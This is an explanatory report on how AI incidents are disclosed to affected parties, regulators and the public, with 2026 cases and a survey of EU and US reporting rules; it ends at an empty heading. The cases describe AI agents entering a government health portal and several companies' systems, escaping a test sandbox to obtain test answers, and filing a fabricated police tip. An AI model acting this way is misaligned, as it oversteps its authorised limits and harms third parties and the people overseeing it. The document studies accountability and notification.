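# Who should be told about AI incidents: affected people, regulators or the public

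## AI incidents and how the people affected heard of them

Notifying someone of an AI incident means telling them that an AI system has caused harm or taken a real-world action that nobody authorised. In direct notice, the company, or an authority acting in its place, writes to the affected people and organisations. In regulator-first reporting, the company reports to a public authority, usually in confidence, and officials decide what others learn. In public disclosure, the company publishes the event to everyone, whether or not it also contacts those affected. In 2026, AI companies still largely decided for themselves, incident by incident, which of these to use.

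People who disagree about notification tend to conflate three separate questions: who hears, how soon, and in how much detail. A company can be quick to tell the wrong people. It can also write to the right organisation at an address nobody monitors, which is roughly what happened in Australia in September 2026. A true and complete account of a break-in may also help the next attacker, a kind of risk usually called an information hazard.

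### Incidents, near-misses and affected parties

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm or to an unauthorised action in the world. Most of that wording comes from a 2024 definition by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries whose definitions other governments often borrow. The OECD definition covers any "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these harms: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The list does not include unauthorised action by itself. Leaving it out would exclude some of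 the best-known events of 2026, in which an AI model got into a stranger's computers and did little measurable damage there, though the owners still minded.

A near-miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. The OECD has a wider term, AI hazard, for anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. In practice, the line between incidents and hazards is unclear. The OECD's public monitor sorts news stories into these two categories, and its entry *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025) classes a successful takeover of smart-home devices through Google's AI assistant as an incident. The stated reasoning, which an AI system wrote, was that the hack had realised the harm "or at least demonstrated" it, though a stricter reader would have called it a hazard.

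An affected party is a person, organisation or community that an incident harmed, acted upon or put at risk. Some affected parties are users of the system, such as a person who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot. Many are third parties, who neither built the system nor used it. For example, a firm whose servers an AI agent enters has no contract with the agent's maker and often no reason to think about that maker. A town may also suffer from one resident's use of a chatbot that most of its people have never opened. The company that builds a model is its developer, and an organisation that uses the model in its own work or service is a deployer. Either may be the first to find out that something went wrong.

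An AI incident can affect both an organisation and the people it serves. If an agent copies records from a hospital's database, the hospital and its patients are both affected, but the developer will usually know only the hospital's name. The patients may therefore depend on the hospital to pass on the developer's notice.

### Detection delay and notice delay

Detection delay is the time from an incident to the company's discovery of it. Notice delay is the time from that discovery to the message that reaches the affected party. News stories usually add the two together, so readers can't tell how long the company knew before it told those affected. During the detection delay, the company doesn't yet know about the incident, so any fault lies in how it monitors its systems. During the notice delay, people inside the company know, and the delay ends only when someone decides to tell those outside.

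It is hard to say when an organisation with thousands of employees "discovered" an incident. An engineer may notice something odd in May, a security team may write it up in August, and an executive may read about it in September. The notice delay can differ by months depending on whose knowledge counts, and the company normally picks the date.

After the affected party is told, there is often a further delay before everyone else is. Whoever holds the news during that time is responsible for the delay, and that may not be the company.

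### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, in the rural town of Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, Canada, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot dead her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher's aide at the secondary school, and then herself. About eight months earlier, in June 2025, an automatic review system at OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had flagged her posts about scenarios of gun violence, and the company banned her account. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities but in the end did not, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

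OpenAI said it did not go to the police because it had not identified credible or imminent planning, so the activity fell short of its threshold for doing so (CFJC Today, *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented ‘horrific’ Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). Van Rootselaar opened a second account after the ban (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). Her conversations with the chatbot have never become public, so nobody outside the company can yet judge how far its use contributed to the killings.

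The province's premier, David Eby, described to reporters OpenAI's contact with provincial officials the week of the shooting. The company had already arranged two meetings that week about possibly opening an office in the province. Rick Glumac, the minister of state for artificial intelligence, met the company at about 1:30 p.m. on 10 February, shortly before police announced an active shooter. Eby's principal secretary, Meghan Sali, met its representatives on 11 February, a couple of hours after police had named Van Rootselaar. Eby said that no one from OpenAI revealed at either meeting that the company had information to be concerned about. On 12 February OpenAI asked Sali how to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the force investigating the killings.

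Eby said the time frame made him angry. The meeting on the 10th gives little reason for that anger, since it began before the police had announced the attack. The meeting on the 11th is harder to excuse, but two hours is little time to match a name to an account banned the previous summer, and staff who had come to talk about an office may not have known. By the 12th somebody at OpenAI clearly did know, and the company tried to get a police contact. Nothing in Eby's account indicates that the company told Sali why it wanted one.

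Also on 12 February, the gaming platform Roblox said publicly that it had removed an account on which Van Rootselaar had built a simulation of a massacre in a shopping mall. CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station, mentioned this in its coverage of the OpenAI story. OpenAI compares badly with Roblox, because its own connection became public only eight days later, when the Journal published its report on Friday 20 February. Canada's federal minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, contacted the company that weekend to ask for more information and summoned its safety staff to Ottawa for the following Tuesday. The Canadian Press' *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) carried a provincial government statement on the 21st about what the province had and had not heard from OpenAI. Ministers were reacting to a newspaper report, and the published accounts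 mention no earlier message from OpenAI to the bereaved families either.

The headline referred to OpenAI staff who "raised alarms" about the suspect months before the shootings. A parent in Tumbler Ridge who read only the headline could have concluded that the police had received a warning in 2025 and ignored it. RCMP Staff Sergeant Kris Clark confirmed that OpenAI had contacted police after the shootings and called the headline "somewhat misleading", because the article described an internal flag and no report to the authorities until afterwards.

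Two complaints against OpenAI have become confused in this case. One is that it failed to warn the police in June 2025, before anyone was hurt. The other is that in February 2026 it did not tell the families or the province that it had banned the killer's account. A duty to warn would require a company to predict what a user will do and to hand private conversations to the police on that basis. Companies will report some harmless users and miss some dangerous ones. A duty to tell would only require a company to disclose what has already happened, which avoids most of the difficulty of prediction.

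Nearly all of the official attention has gone to OpenAI's failure to warn the authorities. In April, some ten weeks after the killings, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a letter in the local newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted them to the shooter. Eby replied on X that the apology was "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The province announced in July that it would sue, and on 21 September its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that it had filed the case in federal court in San Francisco. The claim centres on the failure to notify law enforcement. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended a referral to the RCMP and that the company's leadership refused. This is harsher than the Journal's account, as relayed in April, in which the employees who debated a referral decided against it themselves. No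 court has tested the province's allegation. OpenAI called the shooting an "unspeakable tragedy" and said it remained committed to working with governments and law enforcement.

Sharma also said that the government had asked for the chat records and that OpenAI had refused. So seven months after the shooting, the town knew that the company had flagged the account but not what the account contained.

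### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency responsible for it, ran a web portal with aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, popular with academics. Early in the morning of Friday 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, got into the portal and retrieved data that included some non-public material. Its assignment had been to research medical spending. (It was still the afternoon of 18 June on the American east coast, hence the earlier date in some reports.)

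Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases its chronology on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled them in parliament in November at a senator's request. Few AI incidents are so well documented, and the messages reflect badly on both sides.

By 12 August, 54 days after the entry, OpenAI's security team had gone back over what the company described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and documented the incident internally. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. The internal record may have been made before 12 August, so the detection delay was at most 54 days and the notice delay at least 29.

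OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. Canberra time, which was mid-morning the previous day in San Francisco. The email went to an address that the agency keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public, and it described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had identified and used. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until 2.12 p.m. the next day, about 35 and a half hours later, when the cybersecurity team did its daily check of the inbox.

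On Monday 14 September, staff began checking whether the vulnerability was real, and on Tuesday they confirmed it. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it around 19 September, nine days after the email. In some of the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. Officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on Tuesday 22 September. Gallagher said that before then the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public on Thursday 24 September.

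The government was responsible for those last 14 days. Its agency had OpenAI's message, and an offer to explain it, from 10 September. Some of the time went on sensible work, such as confirming the vulnerability and hardening the system, and an early announcement might have drawn other intruders to a portal with a known hole. The four days between one agency confirming the finding and the Prime Minister's office receiving a warning are harder to defend. The researchers who relied on the portal, and the Australians whose health system it described, waited 97 days from the entry to the announcement. If the August date is accurate, OpenAI's delay in giving notice accounts for less than a third of that time.

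Albanese put all of the blame on OpenAI. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press report, says he described telling Altman by telephone that the company took "way too long" to inform the government and that the way it did so was also unacceptable. His complaint about time counts both the delay in detecting the incident and the delay in reporting it. OpenAI may not have known there was anything to report for as many as 54 of the 83 days before the email, but the remaining 29 days are enough to justify a complaint. Australia's own agencies had not spotted the entry either, and Albanese said an inquiry would look into why.

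He had a better case about how OpenAI reported the incident than it might seem. OpenAI wrote to a tip-off inbox, which is the normal place to report a software flaw and the one an outside researcher would have used. But OpenAI's own agent had gone through the flaw into a government system, and a company whose chief executive can phone the prime minister could have found a person to tell. The email's subject probably made things worse, because "security vulnerability" describes most of what arrives in that inbox.

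The harm looks small. The government said that the agent had accessed no personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. Gallagher said the government had closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. Before it turned to the portal, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from a different body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The published chronology does not include when the institute heard of the attempt.

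OpenAI responded that it had reviewed activity involving several Australian government departments and found that "our models took actions we did not intend". The statement acknowledged the actions without apologising, and neither the Associated Press report nor the chronology of the tabled documents records an apology to Australia, although Altman had written a letter of apology to Tumbler Ridge five months before. The two cases are very different in gravity, but the Australian case is the one in which OpenAI's own system, rather than a user, acted without authorisation.

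### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip through a website where the Philadelphia Police Department collects information about unsolved murders. The model wrote that it remembered a person matching the description near the street in question. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had been "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid filling in forms.

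Anthropic told the police that it discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and it notified them nine days later, on 7 October. It also informed the White House and said it would publish a report on Friday, 9 October, covering this and other cases of unintended behaviour by its models. The police issued their own statement that day, before the report came out, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Two days' notice was short, but it gave the department time to tell the city before the company did.

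The department's complaint was more exact than Albanese's, calling the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was 81 days, which is closer to three months. Detection accounted for nearly nine tenths of that time, so the police would still have waited ten weeks if Anthropic had called them within an hour of finding the tip.

By luck, the tip had no consequences, because the police system marked it as spam and no homicide investigator saw it. It might count as a near-miss under a definition that requires harm. If the definition includes unauthorised action, it is an incident, though that takes a little argument because Anthropic's instructions did not rule the action out. The more natural test seems to be whether anyone at the police department had agreed to receive fabricated evidence from a machine, and nobody had.

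The police were not the only ones affected. The tip also concerned a murdered person's family, and possibly a resident who happened to fit the description. The department did not disclose which case the tip was about, though it may have spoken to the family privately. A relative who had only the news to go on would know that an AI model had invented a witness in one of Philadelphia's unsolved murders, and would have to wonder which one.

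### Hugging Face, and three organisations that had noticed nothing

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that it had detected a significant breach of its systems and that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish. Five days later OpenAI said the agent was its own. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that agents built on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, had left a sealed test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills and tried to get the answers to the test.

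In this case Hugging Face, the affected party, found the intruder itself and disclosed the attack publicly. For five days the public knew of the attack but not whose system was behind it. It is less clear when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face privately. Arnold and Llerena, writing that same month, listed how quickly OpenAI alerted affected parties among the unanswered questions, so the delay can't be worked out from their account.

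The date of discovery is also in doubt. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI admitted that an internal team had seen the models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, and that nobody had escalated it. The US congressman Greg Casar (2026) cited this admission in a letter to Anthropic a week later. Whether the team's observation counts as discovery depends on what the team could have concluded from the signs at the time. Counting from late May, OpenAI had well over a month to look harder.

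OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives an unusually complete timeline. The company began the review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day. By Friday it had found, among 141,006 test runs, three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. On Monday 27 July it notified those organisations and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment was involved. It published its findings on Thursday 30 July.

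The notice delay was therefore three days, two of them a weekend, and the public heard three days after that. This was the fastest dated notice in these cases. Two of the organisations answered, and neither had previously detected anything, as Chan (2026) also reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The third had not responded when Anthropic published, so the public may have learned of that break-in before the organisation did. Anthropic named none of the three, which at least kept the third organisation's name out of the news.

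The earliest incidents date from April, so between 85 and 114 days passed before Anthropic found them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company* (2026) reports the company's statement that neither it nor its targets had noticed until that week. Casar objected in his letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is hard to refute, because the review followed an outside prompt, starting two days after OpenAI's announcement, and needed only about a day to find all three. An earlier letter from the Office of Rep. Casar had asked when Anthropic learned of the incidents and when it first contacted the companies, the two dates needed to calculate the notice delay. In September, Casar complained that Anthropic had still not said how many other times its models had acted outside their authorised limits over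 the past year, or whether it had told anyone about those.

The count of three affected organisations may also be too low. In one incident, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's production data. Anthropic did not say what the rows contained, but if they describe people, the company that holds the data is responsible for telling them. In another, malicious code from the test ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security firm that Anthropic counts among the three. Anthropic also notified the public software registry involved, but its post mentions no notice to the owners of the other 14 systems, and it may have been unable to identify them. In the remaining incident, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it got into one. Each of the others could be called a near-miss, but notifying all their owners would probably have done little good.

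### Google's Gemini

Google was the last to disclose. In May 2026, its Gemini models entered the systems of three companies, also during a test run by Irregular. Google confirmed this on Friday 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular said the breaches in its tests involving Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all one issue, and that it had told the developers in late July. The four then disclosed separately over seven weeks.

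The news reached Google through a series of disclosures that began when one victim, Hugging Face, noticed an intruder and said so. OpenAI then identified itself, and Anthropic checked its own records and told Irregular on 27 July. According to Anthropic, neither firm had known before that week's review that the test machines could reach the internet. Irregular therefore most likely messaged the other developers in the last days of the month, which fits the caption in The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) dating Google's knowledge to the end of July. If Hugging Face had kept its breach to itself, the three companies that Gemini entered might have waited much longer to hear about theirs.

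Google's detection delay was between seven and thirteen weeks, depending on when in May the break-ins happened. Its notice delay to the three companies is unknown. The seven weeks from late July to 18 September, which have attracted most of the criticism, are how long the public waited. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports a statement from Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, that her team had contacted the affected entities. Milwaukee Sun's *Gemini accessed three companies in first known Google AI breakout* quotes her as saying "We ensured the three entities were made aware", which would also be true if Irregular had told them. Neither article gives a date for the contact. The companies may have heard in July, or in September when the Journal was already preparing its story. Google has not named them, and none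 of the reports quotes them.

Google's stated reason for not going public was that "the model acted appropriately", as Adkins put it in a statement. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, connects this to the fact that Gemini reportedly took no information and stopped once it was clear that the systems belonged to real companies. This is a reasonable defence of the model, and Gemini does compare well with the oldest of the three Claude models, which carried on. It is a weaker argument against disclosure, because a company whose systems a stranger has entered wants to know how exposed it was, even if the stranger then behaved well. Google did offer it as a reason for not telling the public, though, and says it made sure that the three companies knew.

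TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that neither Google nor the other developers had publicly apologised for any of these breaches.

### The five cases side by side

The public, more than the organisations involved, heard late and from a reporter or a politician. The Australian agency, the Philadelphia police and at least two of Anthropic's three organisations heard from the developer before any newspaper reported the story, but the people of Tumbler Ridge did not. Hugging Face and Anthropic's three organisations have separate rows in the table because they heard in opposite ways.

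| Case | Incident | Company knew | Affected party's first informant | Public heard | What the affected party could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | 10 February 2026 | Flagged the account in June 2025; sought a police contact on 12 February | Families and town: apparently the Wall Street Journal, 20 February | 20 February | Demand the chat records and sue |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Services Australia: OpenAI's email of 10 September, which staff saw on the 11th | 24 September, from the prime minister | Close the portal and move the data |
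| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | Police: Anthropic, 7 October | 9 October | Check for other fabricated tips; the spam filter had already stopped this one |
| Hugging Face | By 16 July | Signs in late May; date of discovery unclear | Hugging Face itself, by 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Contain the breach, at first without knowing its source |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, 27 July; the third had not answered by 30 July | 30 July | Repair their systems and tell anyone whose data the models had reached |
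| Google's three companies | May | Late July | Google or Irregular, date not public | 18 September | Secure their systems, with less or more time depending on the missing date |

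## Whom AI laws and company policies require to be told

Neither of the two main AI laws in force in 2026, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, required a developer to notify the people its system had harmed or the organisations the system had broken into. Both laws require reports to public officials, but only for events that meet a definition. The intrusions of 2026 may not have met either definition, so the companies could plausibly treat even the report to officials as optional. For any such rule, it is useful to know what triggers a report, who must file it, with which office and by when, and whether anyone outside that office reads it.

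### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The 2024 AI Act has separate incident rules for high-risk systems and for the most capable general models. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, meaning AI used for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, exams and policing, or as a safety part in regulated products such as medical devices. The company that puts such a system on the market (the "provider") must report any "serious incident". This is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list resembles the OECD's but sets a higher bar for most of the harms.

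The general limit for reporting is 15 days after the provider, or the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. It falls to 10 days for a death, and to two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of the law that harms people in several EU countries. Within these limits, a provider should report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the harm, and it may send an incomplete report first. Because the time is counted from awareness, the limits do not restrict how long an incident can go undetected.

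The report goes to the market surveillance authority, the product regulator in the country where the incident happened. That authority tells the European Commission and, if the incident involves fundamental rights, the national bodies that protect them. The EU's general law on product surveillance also lets an authority order a company to warn end users who are at risk, but doesn't require it to. Such a warning would not reach many of the people affected, because they aren't end users. When hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, for example, the end user is the employer.

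Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer such as a bank or hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duty to report. Deployers must also tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, and employers must tell workers before using one in the workplace. An applicant must therefore be told that software helped to rank her, but Article 26 doesn't require anyone to tell her if the software later turns out to have malfunctioned.

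Under the original timetable, Article 73 would have applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The date makes little difference to the 2026 cases, because an agent doing a hacking test or a research task is not a high-risk system under the Act.

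### The EU's rules for the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. According to a summary by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the rule mainly covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These companies have had to comply since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026.

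The EU AI Act's phrase "undue delay" is vague, so a code of practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Meta declined to sign and has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

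In these reports, the company must give the chain of events, a root cause analysis and the corrective steps it has taken or recommends. The code also calls for a description of the harm and of the victim or affected group. The AI Office may therefore hold a document that identifies the victim, but no clause obliges the office or the company to contact the victim. The Act's confidentiality rules also cover the document.

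Signatories must also tell downstream deployers and users how to report incidents. This is the closest the code comes to addressing the people affected, and it involves them as a source of information for the developer.

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but the duty to report incidents applies to every company the law covers.

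The trigger is a "critical safety incident", which has four forms:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, through routes such as biological weapons or an autonomous cyberattack
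- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The developer must report to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. An analysis by the California State Assembly instead describes the limit as 15 days from the incident itself. The earliest of the break-ins that Anthropic found in July 2026 dated from April, so the two deadlines would be about three months apart. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to whichever authority is suited to the danger, such as the police.

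The report can be very short. The codified section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, lists four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The report need not identify who was affected, so the state could receive a fully compliant report and still be unable to tell the victim.

The public will see even less, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's Public Records Act, which lets anyone request government documents. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state would instead share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information. Legislators may be able to use it to see whether incidents are becoming more common, but an organisation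 can't use it to find out that it was affected by one. Any member of the public may report a critical safety incident to the office.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. They set a general reporting deadline of 72 hours, shorter than California's, and keep its 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. In New York the report goes to the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. METR's summary of the two laws lists no duty to notify affected parties. Both laws use California's definition of a critical safety incident, so officials will receive reports of the same few events sooner.

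Illinois's SB 315 creates an unusual route for disclosure by amending the state's whistleblower law to bar retaliation against employees who disclose violations of the Act in good faith. METR points out that the provision names no permitted recipient. It may protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, or perhaps to the victim. The protection covers only disclosures of violations, and a company does not violate the Act by keeping quiet about an incident outside its definition.

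If the American deadlines had applied to the Medicare portal incident, OpenAI would have had to report it well before its email of 10 September. OpenAI had an internal record of the incident by 12 August 2026. Counting from that date, its report would have been due on 15 August under the 72-hour rule, or on 27 August under California's rule. But the report would have gone to an American state agency. California's officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the list doesn't include foreign governments, so the Australian government might not have heard any sooner.

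### Why the 2026 intrusions may have met none of the definitions

Arnold and Llerena applied California's definition to the attack on Hugging Face. The first three forms of incident require actual harm to people or enormous damage, so only the fourth, deception of the developer, could apply, and it has several conditions that must all be met. OpenAI's models did bypass its restrictions and use stolen information in its evaluation. It is less clear whether they deceived OpenAI, since public accounts did not reveal whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The exemption for tests that provoke such behaviour probably doesn't apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to elicit an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought an intrusion with limited financial harm and no injuries was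 far from the mass casualties the law was written to address.

The law does not appear to cover the other cases either. In Philadelphia, Claude tried to mislead the police, but the law covers only deception of the developer. Nobody was injured through the Medicare portal or in the break-ins by Claude and Gemini, and the published accounts describe no deception of the companies that would clearly count. People died at Tumbler Ridge, but a human user killed them, there were fewer than 50 victims, and OpenAI had not lost control of its model. The 24-hour rule would not have applied there even if it had been in force in June 2025, because it covers only what is already a critical safety incident, and a user's alarming conversations are not one.

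Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, also concluded in late November that no breakout so far had clearly met the threshold. A narrow definition is useful because a state emergency office can't read thousands of reports about odd model behaviour. Arnold and Llerena reply that narrow triggers make sense for burdensome disclosures, and this one takes a few lines. They also object that a company often has to investigate before it can tell whether a model deceived it or whether catastrophic risk has risen, and incident reports are meant to prompt that investigation. They seem right about this, because anyone can count injuries, but the fourth form lets the developer decide whether its own incident qualifies before it has to tell anyone.

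Europe's list of harms that make an incident serious may not cover the attack on Hugging Face. As Fischer and Presta explain, the attack killed and injured nobody, and it arguably did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. In non-binding guidance, the Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The code's five-day limit for a serious breach supports this reading, and it is the best argument that OpenAI had to report. OpenAI has also confirmed an incident in which agents filled a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that this incident does not fall cleanly under the code's deadline for security breaches or the one for serious harm.

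The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. This exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory to gather data. An agent's escape into someone else's servers fits that definition poorly, even though it happens in the real world, so the exemption may still apply. The exemption looks weaker for models already on sale, and Arnold and Llerena describe only one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack as unreleased.

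### Where the European Commission's inquiries stand

On 14 October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed this at a summit in Dublin. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, the office acted because it considered the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. She did not mention how quickly the companies had told the organisations their agents broke into.

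Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays that report and a more cautious statement from a Commission spokesperson, who said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Fischer and Presta had written a few days earlier that the AI Office had opened an investigation, which was premature by the spokesperson's account. The Commission had also asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they affected any organisation based in the EU.

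Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches because the incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting round the research exemption by treating the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. A case on that basis could lead to a fine of up to 3% of yearly sales, but it would not settle whether the companies had to report the incidents. The Act contains no duty to tell the victims. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, according to Fischer and Presta.

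### The United States government

No federal law generally requires an AI company to tell anyone about dangerous behaviour by its models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer by Merken and Scarcella (2026), describes more general laws that might apply. Securities rules require a publicly traded company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that the incident is material to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about its product's safety. Health and finance companies have sector rules on compromised personal data. All 50 states also have laws that require companies to notify individuals of a data breach, but only when certain kinds of personal information are exposed.

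None of these fits the 2026 intrusions well. The materiality test measures an event's importance to the company's own investors, and three small break-ins elsewhere matter very little to the shareholders of a company the size of Google's parent. The state breach laws could be more relevant if the production data that one of the Claude models reached included the kind of personal information they cover.

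One bill before Congress in September 2026 would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight, before any harm occurs. Another, a Senate proposal, would create a duty of care and let the secretary of commerce demand evidence that companies are taking precautions. Merken and Scarcella mention only the government as a recipient, so it is unclear whether victims would be told under either bill.

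The administration has preferred agreements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI). Fischer and Presta describe it as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits, and they mention no duty to notify anyone.

The most relevant federal document is voluntary. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. Three of them cover reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly. The document treats contacting affected parties as a separate practice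 from reporting to officials, which none of the AI laws does. It also advises companies to set up a channel for affected third parties to report incidents to them.

The agencies' definition fits what happened in 2026 much better than the state laws do. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit" policies or controls, even if nobody is injured. The document gives unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example, and because implicit policies count, the definition fits the Philadelphia tip fairly well. The agencies also cover near-misses if the risk was reasonably foreseeable or imminent.

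Companies could dispute whether some incidents meet the definition. Google has said that Gemini acted appropriately, and a company could argue that a model told to break into test targets, on machines that people had wrongly connected to the internet, was following instructions. The examples weaken that argument because they include an agent that exploits a misconfiguration caused by human error. Tumbler Ridge falls outside the definition because the danger came from a user. The agencies say that some of the practices may depend on the incident's severity, but they leave the severity scale to future work.

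A company can ignore all of this without penalty. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the things still to clarify. For example, the federal government has not yet settled whether the developer or the hospital should tell the patient when a developer's model misbehaves inside a hospital's own software.

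### Canada and Australia

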